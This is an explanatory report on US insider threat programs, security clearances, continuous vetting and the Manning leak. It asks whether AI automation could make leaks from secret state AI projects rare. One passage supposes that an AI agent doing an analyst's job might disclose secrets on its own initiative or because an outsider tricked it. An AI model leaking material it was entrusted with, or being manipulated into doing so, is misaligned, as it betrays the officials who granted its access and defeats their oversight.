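# Insider threat programs, AI automation and the chance of future leaks from state AI projects

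## Who can leak a state secret, and why the number may fall

An insider threat program is the set of rules, staff and software an organization uses to deter, detect and stop harm by its own people. United States policy defines the insider threat as the danger that a person with authorized access will use it, knowingly or not, in a way that harms national security. The definition expressly covers disclosing secrets to the press. Federal agencies have been building these programs since 2011, the year after WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, released hundreds of thousands of files from an Army analyst.

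More recently, AI systems have begun to do the kinds of work that people with access to secrets do, such as writing code, sifting documents and running experiments. Together, the two developments suggest that a government could keep some secrets with far fewer people knowing them. One such secret would be a state AI project, meaning an at least partly secret effort to build or use advanced AI, which a government runs or controls through companies. The public might hear of it only if someone inside was able and willing to reveal it.

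### Clearances, need-to-know and compartments

The United States sorts classified information into three levels according to how much its disclosure would harm national security. Disclosure would cause damage if the information is confidential, serious damage if it is secret, and "exceptionally grave" damage if it is top secret. A security clearance is a federal agency's judgment that a person is eligible to see information up to one of these levels. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that a clearance alone doesn't give anyone access to any particular document.

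People can get a security clearance only if an agency sponsors them for a specific job. Investigators then look into their past, and federal adjudicators weigh the findings against thirteen guidelines on matters such as foreign ties, debts, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Employees of private contractors go through the same process. With limited exceptions, only US citizens qualify. The president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices do not need a clearance, but congressional staff do.

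To read a given secret, a cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, someone in the executive branch must determine that the person needs that specific information to perform or help with a lawful government task. A top secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle a Navy engineer to read reports from the CIA's informants.

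Some secrets are also kept in compartments, which are open only to named people, whatever clearance others hold. Sensitive compartmented information covers intelligence sources and methods, while special access programs protect highly sensitive projects and policies. Only a few senior officials, such as the secretary of defense and the attorney general, may create a special access program. They must either cite a statute that requires it or find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level are not enough. The 2009 order also requires that the number of people with regular access be "reasonably small". A secret AI project would be an obvious candidate for this treatment.

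The latest government-wide count of people with clearances is about 5.4 million as of October 1, 2022, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). That figure is on the high side because it includes people who are eligible only for "sensitive" government positions and not for classified information. The Congressional Research Service gives a narrower total of about 4.2 million in October 2019. Nearly 1.4 million of those clearances were top secret, and almost half of the top secret ones belonged to contractors and others whom the government could not identify as its own employees. Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* reports that David Cattler, who directed the agency that runs most background checks, spoke of roughly four million clearance holders in December 2024.

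These numbers are best treated as approximate. GAO checked 28 statistics that agencies had reported on the size of this population and found 14 inaccurate and 10 incomplete.

Far fewer people have access to secrets than are eligible for it. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, draws on data from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. It reports that about 5.5 million people were eligible in early fiscal year 2026, up from 4.6 million in 2021, but that the number with current access had stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 million for several years. The other three million or so held no post that required access. The data come from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) attributes the steady growth in both groups to a surge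 in hiring of uniformed military personnel and federal law enforcement. The report's totals include some people who have already left and omit four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency.

Officials worried about the growing number of people with security clearances long before AI became a factor. The Federation of American Scientists (2012), a research group that follows government secrecy, reported a rise from 4.7 million cleared people in 2010 to 4.86 million in 2011. By October 2013 the total was 5.1 million, 60% of whom actually had access to secrets, according to the Federation's *Security-Cleared Population Rises to 5.1 Million*. In a review at the time, the White House budget office warned that each increase cost money and exposed secrets, often very sensitive ones, to more people.

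The total number of people with security clearances is growing at present, but AI might reduce the number who know any particular secret.

### Leaks, espionage and whistleblowing

A leak is an unauthorized disclosure of secret information to the press or the public. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, gave most of it to *The New York Times*.

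Espionage here means passing secrets to a foreign state. In 1985, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames began selling Moscow the names of Soviet officials secretly working for the United States. He continued until the FBI arrested him in 1994, and the public learned nothing from him in that time.

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing, and it is lawful when the report goes through a protected channel, such as an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or a congressional intelligence committee. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint with the intelligence community's inspector general about a phone call between President Trump and the president of Ukraine. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

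Whistleblowing, leaking and espionage differ in who receives the information, but everyday usage blurs them. Admirers often call a leaker a whistleblower, and prosecutors charge leakers under the Espionage Act of 1917 even when no foreign government was involved. A report to an inspector general stays among people entitled to hear it, so a secret project can produce many lawful complaints and remain unknown to the public.

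### The Manning disclosures

Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst, arrived in Iraq in October 2009 at age 21. She held a top secret clearance, and her job gave her access to SIPRNet, the network on which the Departments of Defense and State share information classified up to the secret level. She later said that a superior suggested in late 2009 that the State Department's online collection of diplomatic cables might be useful to the analysts. She read every cable that dealt with Iraq and then began looking through the rest. The network had no controls that limited analysts in Iraq to material about Iraq. The first cable WikiLeaks published, in February 2010, came from the embassy in Iceland.

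Manning gave WikiLeaks an unprecedented volume of files. They included about 91,000 military reports from the war in Afghanistan and some 390,000 from Iraq, most of them short accounts that troops had entered in a shared database. She also passed on 251,287 diplomatic cables from 274 embassies, consulates and missions, the oldest dating from 1966, and a video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad. Getting the files out took little skill, as she copied them onto rewritable discs and carried the discs out of the workplace. The charges later brought against her included nine counts of disobeying regulations, mostly about computers, such as adding unauthorized software to a machine and bypassing its security mechanisms.

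Investigators identified Manning through a tip rather than a network alarm. In May 2010 she described what she had done in online chats with Adrian Lamo, a computer hacker she had never met, and word from Lamo reached the Army's criminal investigators. They arrested her the same month, about two months before WikiLeaks published the Afghan reports and half a year before it began to release the cables in bulk. Attribution, the work of establishing who was responsible for a leak, therefore rested on her confession and was largely complete before most of the material was public. Forensic examiners later reconstructed much of her activity from server records, including her searches for the word "WikiLeaks", but nobody had acted on those records in time.

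In July 2013 a court-martial convicted Manning of violating the Espionage Act and of other offenses, but acquitted her of aiding the enemy, the most serious charge. She received a 35-year sentence, which President Obama commuted, and left prison in 2017 after seven years in confinement.

The case persuaded officials in Washington that the government controlled entry to its classified networks but paid too little attention to what people did once inside. Manning had passed a background investigation, and her job called for wide reading. In practice, need-to-know depended largely on the self-restraint of people in her position. This broad access was partly deliberate. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, official inquiries had blamed agencies for failing to share what they knew, so the 2009 order on classification required agency heads to make secrets accessible "to the maximum extent possible"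 to people who met the conditions. Officials wanted to keep this sharing, so they set out to monitor the people who used it. In October 2011 Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which directed agencies with classified networks to set up insider threat programs.

### The pool of potential leakers

Hardly any of the millions of people with clearances could reveal a given secret. The potential leakers are the people who meet three conditions at once.

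- **Access.** The person can see the documents, the systems or the work itself. A clearance is not enough, as most clearance holders are outside any given compartment.
- **Understanding.** The person grasps what the material means. A technician who replaces disks in a secret data center has physical access to a great deal and may have no idea what the machines are computing.
- **Willingness.** The person might disclose it. Motives vary, from conscience to resentment or vanity, and a person who would never have considered it on joining a project may come to do so years later.

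Manning met all three conditions. She had access to the reports through SIPRNet, her training as an analyst let her understand what they showed as a whole, and by early 2010 she had decided that the public should read them.

Suppose 1,000 people have access to a project, 300 of them understand what it is for, and one in a hundred of those 300 might disclose it. That leaves three potential leakers. A government can reduce that number by giving fewer people access, telling them less, or making those who understand the project less likely to talk. Any one of these can work on its own, because a potential leaker must meet all three conditions.

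The argument that leaks from a state AI project will become rare builds on this. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A leak needs a person who has access to the secret, understands it and is willing to disclose it.
2. Insider threat programs reduce people's willingness to leak, or stop them in time.
3. AI systems will replace many of the people who have access.
4. The AI systems will not leak.
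5. Therefore leaks from a state AI project will become rare.

Premise 2 concerns the one-in-a-hundred figure in the sum. Staff may decide not to leak if they expect the government to trace any disclosure to them. If they are not deterred, an insider threat program may still detect unusual copying, or withdraw a troubled employee's access, before anything gets out. Premise 3 concerns the figure of 1,000, and therefore the 300. If software does the work of most of a project's engineers and analysts, the government never needs to bring those people into the compartment and does not have to predict how they would behave.

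A small staff and close monitoring can occur separately. A country with poor monitoring could still run a project with a tiny staff, and a large project could in principle watch its people so closely that none of them got a document out. The full argument relies on both, with monitoring directed at the few people who remain after automation.

The argument includes premise 4 because premise 1 covers only persons. An AI system that takes over an analyst's job also gets the analyst's access, and it must in some working sense understand the material to do the job properly. It would then meet two of the three conditions. If it could also disclose the material, on its own initiative or because an outsider tricked it, each replacement would only substitute one possible source of a leak for another.

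The conclusion is only that leaks will be rare. One person with one document can be enough to expose a project, so some chance of a leak remains even if very few people know the secret. How small that chance becomes depends on how many people a state AI project would still have to tell.

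## The National Insider Threat Policy of 2012

Whether insider threat programs deter leakers or stop them in time depends first on what agencies have to do. Those duties come from Executive Order 13587 of October 7, 2011, and the policy that President Obama issued on November 21, 2012, with minimum standards that bind the whole executive branch. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* reprints both.

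### The 2011 order and its task force

The order applies to every agency that operates or uses a classified computer network, and to everyone on those networks, including contractors. Each agency head must set up an insider threat program and name a senior official to oversee the sharing and safeguarding of classified information. The agency must also assess its own compliance and report the results every year to a steering committee led by officials from the White House budget office and the president's national security staff.

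The order also created an interagency body, now called the National Insider Threat Task Force. The attorney general chairs it jointly with the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. The FBI, what is now the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, and other agencies supply staff. The center coordinates work against foreign spies and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

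The task force had one year to write minimum standards. Its continuing job is to help agencies meet them and to assess independently whether they do, but under section 7(d) of the order, it must consult the head of another agency before examining that agency's facilities or systems. It reports its findings to the steering committee, and the order sets no penalty for an agency that falls short.

### What agencies must do

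The standards came out about six weeks after the order's deadline. Agencies then had 180 days, until May 2013, to establish a program. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) groups the 26 standards under six headings.

An agency head must first put one or more senior officials in charge of the program. These officials write the agency's policy, recommend a budget and report each year on progress, risks and obstacles. They must consult the agency's lawyers and civil liberties officials, and limit access to the program's records to staff who need them.

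The program must then bring together information that different offices hold. A security office may know that an employee failed to report a trip abroad, while the personnel office knows of a disciplinary case and the network administrators have a log of unusually large print jobs. None of these means much alone. The standards therefore require agency heads to give program staff regular access to the relevant files, including:

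- personnel security files, polygraph reports, building access records, travel records, reports of foreign contacts and financial disclosures
- usernames and aliases, levels of network access, audit data, print logs and unauthorized use of removable media
- payroll and disciplinary files, requests to do outside work and personal contact records

The removable media records should expose copying like Manning's. Program staff review what they gather and refer a possible threat to security officers, counterintelligence, the inspector general or law enforcement. Information held by special access programs is an exception, because it may be available only if the senior official asks for it. In a secret AI project, the analysts might therefore know least about the people in the most closely guarded compartments.

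Each agency must also have the technical capability, "subject to appropriate approvals", to monitor what users do on all classified networks, either by itself or through an agreement with the agency that runs the network. The standard does not require constant monitoring of every user. The policy describes software with triggers that flag unusual behavior for analysts to examine.

All cleared employees must also sign an agreement acknowledging that their activity is subject to monitoring and that the government could use it against them in a criminal, security or administrative proceeding. The agreement covers unclassified networks and portable devices as well as classified networks. Banners on the networks remind users of this. These notices protect the agency legally and may also deter leaks, since monitoring can discourage only potential leakers who know about it.

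Finally, cleared employees must take insider threat training within 30 days of starting work or gaining access to classified information, and every year after that. They learn how foreign services recruit insiders, which behavior may indicate a threat, and how to report it, so the agency can draw on co-workers' reports as well as network logs. The agency must verify that everyone has completed the training and run an internal website with a secure way to report concerns.

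### Who counts as an insider

The policy's definition of an insider threat lists the "unauthorized disclosure of national security information" alongside espionage, terrorism and the loss or degradation of an agency's resources. The Federation of American Scientists highlighted this grouping in the title of *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists*, written after the White House text became public in 2013. The government had kept the policy unpublished for about seven months and released it after two reporters obtained a copy.

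Grouping leakers with spies makes some practical sense because both start by collecting material they have no good reason to collect, so the same records may expose either. But a spy usually needs to stay hidden for years, whereas a leaker may need only one successful disclosure. A program that takes months to notice unusual copying could still catch a long-serving spy but be far too late to prevent a leak. The definition also includes unwitting harm, so a careless employee can be an insider threat.

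The policy defines an insider as "any person" with authorized access to a government resource, which may be information, a building, equipment, a network or other personnel. This covers many more people than those who hold clearances. However, the policy doesn't define "person", and it was issued before AI agents (software that can carry out long tasks by itself) did any work on classified networks. On an ordinary reading, an AI agent is not a person and so cannot be an insider. It also can't meaningfully sign a consent agreement, and it has no finances or foreign travel to report.

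Some of the duties could still apply to AI agents indirectly. The monitoring standard covers user activity, and an agent working through an account on a classified network would leave audit data just as a human user does. If the agent disclosed a secret, investigators might treat the employee who had given it access as the unwitting insider, even if the employee had followed all the rules.

Congress has begun to examine part of the gap. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a provision that would have the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer review whether the agencies' access controls are adequate for information that AI agents use. The director of national intelligence would also have to issue guidance on using such agents. The committee recommended in August 2026 that the bill pass.

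The policy's definition of an employee excludes the president and vice president, so they don't have to sign the monitoring agreement or take the training. Cabinet secretaries and other political appointees do, because they work for an agency. The policy binds only the executive branch, so it doesn't cover members of Congress or their staff. These programs would therefore not cover some of the people most likely to know about a state AI project, however small its staff.

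### Contractors

The private companies that develop advanced AI would probably join a state AI project as contractors. The policy counts contractors and subcontractors as employees. A federal regulation, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, also requires companies with access to classified information to run their own insider threat programs.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026), dated May 20, summarizes what this involves. A company must write down its procedures and appoint a senior official for the program. The official must be a US citizen and an employee with a clearance as high as the facility's. In a small firm, this may be the person who already handles security. The company must gather and report signs of an insider threat, as well as adverse information that could affect a cleared employee's eligibility.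 Cleared employees must complete the awareness training before they get access to classified information, so contractors don't have the 30 days that the 2012 standards allow. The letter explains existing rules and has no legal force of its own.

In practice, who monitors a contractor's staff depends on how the company, the agency it works for and the government's industrial security overseers divide the work. The task force's 2024 guide advises agencies to agree with those overseers on how to monitor contractors' network activity and how the contractor's program will relate to the agency's. A company that builds AI models on its own classified systems could therefore be the first organization to notice an employee behaving oddly, and for some time the only one.

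Outside checks on contractors are fairly infrequent. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and conducted over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025. At that rate, the average facility would wait more than two and a half years between reviews, while Defense Department guidance sets a general baseline of 12 or 18 months. The gap may matter less for cleared facilities that hold no classified material on site. The agency recorded 815 security violations that year and more than 1,000 weaknesses that companies had yet to fix. These figures mostly measure how well companies follow the rules, not how many leaks occur, since a violation can be as mundane as a classified file turning up on an unclassified system.

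### The whistleblower exemption

Under Section 7(e) of the 2011 order, insider threat programs "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate disclosures" that are lawful and protected under whistleblower statutes, the Inspector General Act or similar rules. The section does not protect employees who leak information outside those rules.

The word "seek" limits the exemption to what the programs aim at, so monitoring software that records all printing will still record a whistleblower's printing. An analyst may also have to look at a communication to learn that the law protects it. Under Section 7(i), the order creates no right enforceable in court, so employees who believe that a program has unlawfully targeted them must rely on other laws. The 2012 policy calls for telling employees how the government protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but the standards' minimum list of training topics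 doesn't mention whistleblowing.

Critics argued that the programs blurred the distinction in practice. *Obama's crackdown views leaks as aiding enemies of U.S.*, a McClatchy newspapers investigation by Taylor and Landay (2013), reported that the initiative required federal employees to keep closer watch on one another and urged managers to punish those who failed to report suspicions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's version, *Leaking is aiding the enemies of the United States*, quotes a June 2012 Defense Department strategy that told officials to "hammer this fact home" that "leaking is tantamount to aiding the enemies of the United States". McClatchy also found that some agencies were using broad definitions of insider threat to pursue disclosures of unclassified information. The strategy predates the November policy by five months, so its language shows how one department understood the program,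 not what the White House text required.

A second McClatchy story that July reported that the behavioral profiling behind co-worker reporting had not been scientifically proven to work. The security technologist Bruce Schneier drew attention to the story, and in *Obama's Continuing War Against Leakers* (2013) he called the combination of profiling and reports from colleagues unlikely to succeed. FBI training slides (2014) listed leaks to the media as a category of threat and defined the danger as giving "sensitive/classified information" to an unauthorized person, a definition that covers more than official secrets.

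Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican and longtime advocate for whistleblowers, asked the FBI for its insider threat training materials in a letter that set a deadline of January 14, 2014. He wanted to see whether the materials, which included two films called *Betrayed* and *Game of Pawns*, gave adequate guidance on protecting whistleblowers. Grassley later described an FBI briefing for Senate staff in a speech quoted in *Chuck Grassley*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel. He said an FBI official told the staff that whistleblowers must "register" to be protected, so that the program would know to avoid them. By his account, the FBI team refused to discuss whistleblowers further and left after about ten minutes. Whistleblowers who relied on confidentiality would lose it by registering.

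The FBI disputed this account. A spokesman told *The Washington Post* that the bureau had no plan to register whistleblowers and that the nature of the briefing had been misunderstood (*Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say*).

Grassley's other concern was monitoring. In February 2014 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the government needed a way to monitor clearance holders' electronic behavior on and off the job. That June Wyden and Grassley (2014) wrote to ask Clapper how such monitoring would treat communications with Congress, and to urge that whistleblowers still be able to report anonymously. According to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, the government replied that the new programs would not intentionally target whistleblowers, but that some safeguards were still under development.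 The senators also wanted procedures to protect communications with Congress that the programs collected by accident.

Techdirt's *FBI Abruptly Walks Out On Senate Briefing* took the objection further and argued that people who distrust the official channels will go directly to journalists. If so, a program could frighten some employees out of leaking but push others towards it by making the lawful alternative look dangerous. We can't easily tell how often either happens, because someone who decides not to report wrongdoing usually leaves no record of the decision. The mechanism is still plausible, so stricter monitoring may not always reduce the number of people willing to leak.

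Later guidance gives whistleblowers somewhat more attention. The task force's 2024 guide recommends that officials responsible for whistleblower protection join the working group that designs an agency's program. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would require inspectors general to give whistleblowers security guidance within seven days of learning that they intend to contact the intelligence committees. That would help people who want to report secret wrongdoing to Congress but don't know how to do it without breaking classification rules.

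### How far agencies have complied

Agencies were slow to put the standards into practice. ODNI's *Full Operating Capability* defines a program as fully operational when it meets all 26 standards. Only about half a dozen agencies met the government's December 2016 deadline for this, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. The task force was working with about 90 agencies at the time.

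In November 2018 the task force published a "maturity framework" of 19 ways agencies could go beyond the minimum. Agencies could choose which to adopt, with no deadline and no formal assessment. The accompanying questions and answers acknowledged that many agencies had yet to meet the basic standards, and said that the task force would eventually add measures of effectiveness to its assessments. Until then, an agency could pass by showing that it had the required staff, agreements, training and software, whether or not these had ever stopped a leak.

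The Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, is the best documented case of a program that fell short. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) found that seven required measures were still missing nine years after the department set up its program in 2014, although independent reviewers had by then made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. The department did not ensure that employees were trained to recognize and report threats. It had also split the program between two offices that reported separately to the secretary, with the senior official in charge in one and the staff who analyzed incidents in the other. Four of the missing measures had appeared in a March 2022 memo from ODNI, according to Defense One (2023).

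The department issued a new order in December 2024 that put the analysts under the senior official and spelled out contractors' duties. By spring 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations. The two that remain open are about tracking what reviewers recommend and working out how much money and staff the program needs.

The task force's 2024 guide draws on assessments of more than 97 agencies and reports "considerable progress", but warns of "a long road ahead". An average across these agencies may be a poor predictor of how well a secret AI project would be protected, because many of them hold few secrets. Such a project would probably belong to a defense or intelligence agency, which can impose stricter rules than the 2012 minimum. But the Energy Department's record shows that an agency can be responsible for very dangerous secrets and still have an incomplete program.

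### Cuts and changes in 2025 and 2026

The organization that houses the task force has since shrunk. In 2025 ODNI announced a plan to shrink by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. A reorganization left the National Counterintelligence and Security Center with one acting director in place of six senior and assistant directors, a former official said in Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025). Others expected further cuts. Closing the center would require an act of Congress.

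ODNI as a whole had about 2,000 employees in January 2025 and little more than half that by July 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*, 2026). On July 28, its acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30% staff reduction and a fifth, "near final" round of dismissals (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026).

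The exact size of ODNI's workforce is classified, so it is hard to tell how many people still work for the National Insider Threat Task Force. The task force may be especially exposed to cuts because it relies on staff from other agencies, and most of the people who left ODNI in the summer of 2026 were intelligence officers whom ODNI had sent back to their home agencies. The task force's website still lists training courses for 2026, but the latest dated announcement there is from 2024.

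Its home could also change. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) proposed moving the counterintelligence center to the FBI, while a House version of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* provided for a new National Counterintelligence Center.

Agencies run and pay for their own programs, so the cuts don't end any monitoring or exempt any agency from the 2012 standards. The cuts are more likely to reduce outside assessments, training and advice. That would probably hurt weak programs most, since strong ones at the large intelligence agencies need less help.

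The core duties still come from the 2011 and 2012 documents, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency cited as their source in May 2026. A month later, President Trump rescinded a related 1990 directive through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). The 2011 order had relied on that directive for the powers of the defense secretary and the head of the National Security Agency to set technical safeguards for classified networks. The memorandum doesn't mention insider threats, and it is not to be read as implicitly altering existing executive orders.

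The memorandum could still affect monitoring. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for classified networks, 90 days to review all its existing directives and another 90 to rescind or harmonize those it selected. The review covers Directive 504, which contains the detailed requirement to monitor user activity. The timetable runs to about December 2026.

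## Continuous vetting of clearance holders

Insider threat programs mainly monitor what people do at work. The government uses a separate process, personnel vetting, to decide whether clearance holders should keep their clearances. For decades, officials reinvestigated people with top secret clearances about every five years and people with secret clearances about every ten. Someone who ran up large debts just after a periodic reinvestigation could keep a clearance for years before anyone looked again.

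The schedule also slipped. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article by Jones for a recruitment site, cites a 2017 government guide that put the interval for top secret clearances at six years because of a backlog. By April 2018 about 725,000 cases of all kinds were waiting, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025).

### From scheduled checks to continuous ones

The first change was continuous evaluation, in which computers check records on clearance holders between scheduled reinvestigations. An executive order of January 2017 required it for everyone eligible for classified information and left the details to the director of national intelligence. In 2018 the Performance Accountability Council began a wider reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. Its continuous vetting uses the same kind of automated checks but replaces scheduled reinvestigations.

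A 1995 executive order still requires cleared employees to undergo periodic reinvestigation. As Jones explains, ODNI and the federal personnel office declared in February 2020 that agencies satisfy this requirement if they enroll those employees in a continuous vetting program that meets minimum standards. Officials could therefore bring back scheduled reinvestigations without a new law or executive order.

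Agencies have almost abolished reinvestigations for now. They scheduled 7,716 in the first three months of 2025 and only 73 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. At the end of June 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) stopped offering them, with a few exceptions. DCSA makes 85% of the government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025). Instead of being reinvestigated, cleared contractors must file an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of clearance, ExecutiveGov reported in May.

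A reinvestigation for a top secret clearance normally included an interview with the holder and conversations with people who knew them. Under continuous vetting, someone whose records stay clean may go the rest of their career without another such interview, so investigators may miss warning signs, such as a colleague's remark that an analyst has grown bitter about the work. It is hard to know how often investigators heard such things, and personal contact did not guarantee that a spy would be caught. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph examinations while selling secrets to Moscow.

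### How an alert becomes a decision

Suppose police arrest an engineer at a defense contractor for drunk driving. The engineer has a top secret clearance and no previous record.

DCSA will hear of the arrest quickly if it has enrolled the engineer in Rap Back, an FBI service. The FBI keeps enrolled people's fingerprints, compares them with new ones it receives, and notifies DCSA when a person's criminal record changes. DCSA (2026) planned to enroll contractors in phases from April 1, 2026, beginning with people whose fingerprints it had received since May 2018. Contractors with no fingerprints on file come last, and in February the agency had no date for them. If the engineer is in that group, DCSA will have to learn of the arrest from another record check, the company or the engineer.

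Other alerts may come from a credit report showing unpaid debts or border records showing a foreign trip. Clearance holders still have to report such events themselves, so a trip the engineer never mentioned looks worse than one already reported.

An analyst then validates the alert by confirming that the record belongs to the engineer, that it is serious enough to matter and that the agency did not already know about it. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* separates "actionable" alerts, which contain new information, from those that the person or someone else had already reported.

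If DCSA did not already know about the arrest, it asks the engineer for an explanation and may open an investigation to collect court records and interview the engineer. The process can take a while. The agency has had trouble reaching some of the people who set off alerts, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). LaToya Coleman, head of security at the contractor MANTECH, told an advisory committee that September that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new positions or programs.

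Finally, an adjudicator weighs the facts against the same thirteen guidelines used for new applicants. A single drunk-driving arrest often ends with a warning or no change to the clearance, but a second arrest, or a lie about the first, is more serious. If DCSA proposes to revoke the clearance, it sends the engineer a written statement of reasons. The engineer can reply, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and appeal the result. The government can suspend the engineer's access during this process.

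The managers of a secret compartment can act sooner, because they decide who needs to know and can take the engineer off the project without revoking the engineer's clearance. This power may matter more than revocation for a secret AI project, since managers can use it when a suspicion is too weak to justify revoking a clearance.

### Enrollment and alerts in 2026

By the end of June 2026, agencies had enrolled 78% of the vetted workforce in continuous vetting, up from 72% nine months earlier, according to the Performance Accountability Council. This workforce is much larger than the group of clearance holders because it also includes people in low-risk jobs and people in "public trust" jobs, who could damage confidence in the government but not national security. Agencies had enrolled 54% of public trust staff, although the original target was to enroll all of them by September 2025. Agencies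 are due to start enrolling low-risk staff in 2027 and to have everyone enrolled by September 2028.

Agencies enrolled clearance holders in continuous vetting first. The council announced in its *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025) that agencies had enrolled the entire national security workforce, which would include the staff of a state AI project.

Estimates of total enrollment differ. A DCSA official said in September 2026 that about 948,000 contractor employees were enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies about 3.8 million overall. The council's chart suggests between 4.4 and 5 million across the government. The higher figure may include people whom other agencies enroll through their own systems.

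The Performance Accountability Council reported that in late 2025 continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. That is about 4.5 a year. Jones notes that the rate for clearance holders alone could be higher, because the checks on public trust staff have drawn on fewer sources.

Jones measured the bars on the council's charts, which don't show exact figures, and estimated that actionable alerts peaked near 125,000 in the summer of 2025, then fell to around 50,000 in each of the next two quarters. The lower estimate fits the official rate, which would give 43,000 to 57,000 alerts a quarter for an enrolled population of 3.8 to 5 million. Despite the estimated drop in alerts, DCSA's inventory of alert cases that needed further investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026.

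Agencies don't seem to count alerts in the same way. The Department of Homeland Security reported handling more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, several times DCSA's highest total. Homeland Security rated 92% of them low-risk, 6% medium-risk and 2% high-risk, and took an average of 13 days to review each one.

### Delays and gaps in the checks

GAO noted in May 2025 that DCSA's director had confirmed that some people enrolled in continuous vetting were not being continuously vetted, and that agencies differed in how many information sources they checked people against. Two members of Congress had raised the same worry about national security staff in December 2024, according to Defense One.

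The government is introducing continuous vetting in three stages, numbered 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0, and clearance holders are now at 1.5. The council expects the last stage in fiscal year 2028, if the software needed for it, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), is ready. The Defense Department began building NBIS in 2016, after hackers stole vetting files on more than 22 million people.

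NBIS was supposed to be finished in 2019. Czyz (2026) told Congress on GAO's behalf, in *Personnel Vetting*, that the department had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems by 2024 and expected to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031. GAO judged the new cost estimate reliable but the schedule unreliable. Justin Overbaugh, then DCSA's acting director, said at the same hearing that earlier assurances from the agency's leaders had been "too rosy" (Overbaugh (2026), *An Update on DOD’s Struggling Background Check System*).

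In early 2026 the council also lowered its rating of its own progress from "fair" to "poor" on the part of the reform that includes continuous vetting, and it kept that rating in the next report. Some of the statistics behind such judgments are weak. GAO found that 86% of the data it reviewed on agencies' clearance processing times were inaccurate.

### AI in background checks

Much of the automation in vetting is fairly simple. A service called eVetting applies fixed rules to background investigations and approves cases with no problems or only minor ones, leaving adjudicators to work on the harder cases. In 2025 it produced more than 102,000 favorable decisions across 34 agencies and saved about 41 days per case, based on the council's estimate of the total time saved. By June 2026, 39 agencies were using it, out of a target of 68.

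DCSA has begun to add AI to continuous vetting. One of its officials described the aim as having AI make "little tiny decisions" and bring the results to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). In its plan for 2026 to 2028, the agency calls for at least ten AI pilots to be in regular use by March 2027 and promises that "people will own every trust decision" (DCSA, 2026).

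That promise is hard to reconcile with some of the automation already planned. Overbaugh told Congress that certain public trust applicants would pass through initial vetting and a trust determination automatically, and that automated rules would help agencies grant more people interim secret clearances. People write and approve the rules, but no one has to review each case. The automatic decisions described so far favor the applicant, and a person still decides whether someone should lose a clearance.

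There are reasons to keep the final decision with human adjudicators. The Pentagon also plans to use AI to check the China ties of university researchers it funds. Experts warned that AI could misunderstand research partnerships and miss real espionage unless humans made the final judgment (Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*). Clearance adjudicators face similar problems. A bank record looks the same whether a payment to a relative abroad is a family duty or a sign of foreign pressure.

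AI could make continuous vetting much more thorough by reviewing every alert quickly and connecting records that no analyst has time to compare, but it would still work mostly from the records that vetting already uses.

### What records show about a conscientious leaker

Automated checks are well suited to finding someone like Ames. He had debts when he began spying, and he later paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning a CIA salary. Both would leave traces in financial or property records and bear on a plausible motive for selling secrets.

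An engineer on a secret AI project might pay every bill, have no arrests and never vacation abroad, yet conclude after two years of work that the project is dangerous and that the public has a right to know about it. Her conclusion would not change her credit report, criminal record or travel history. She could also answer every question on the five-year questionnaire truthfully without revealing her doubts, because it asks about events and associations.

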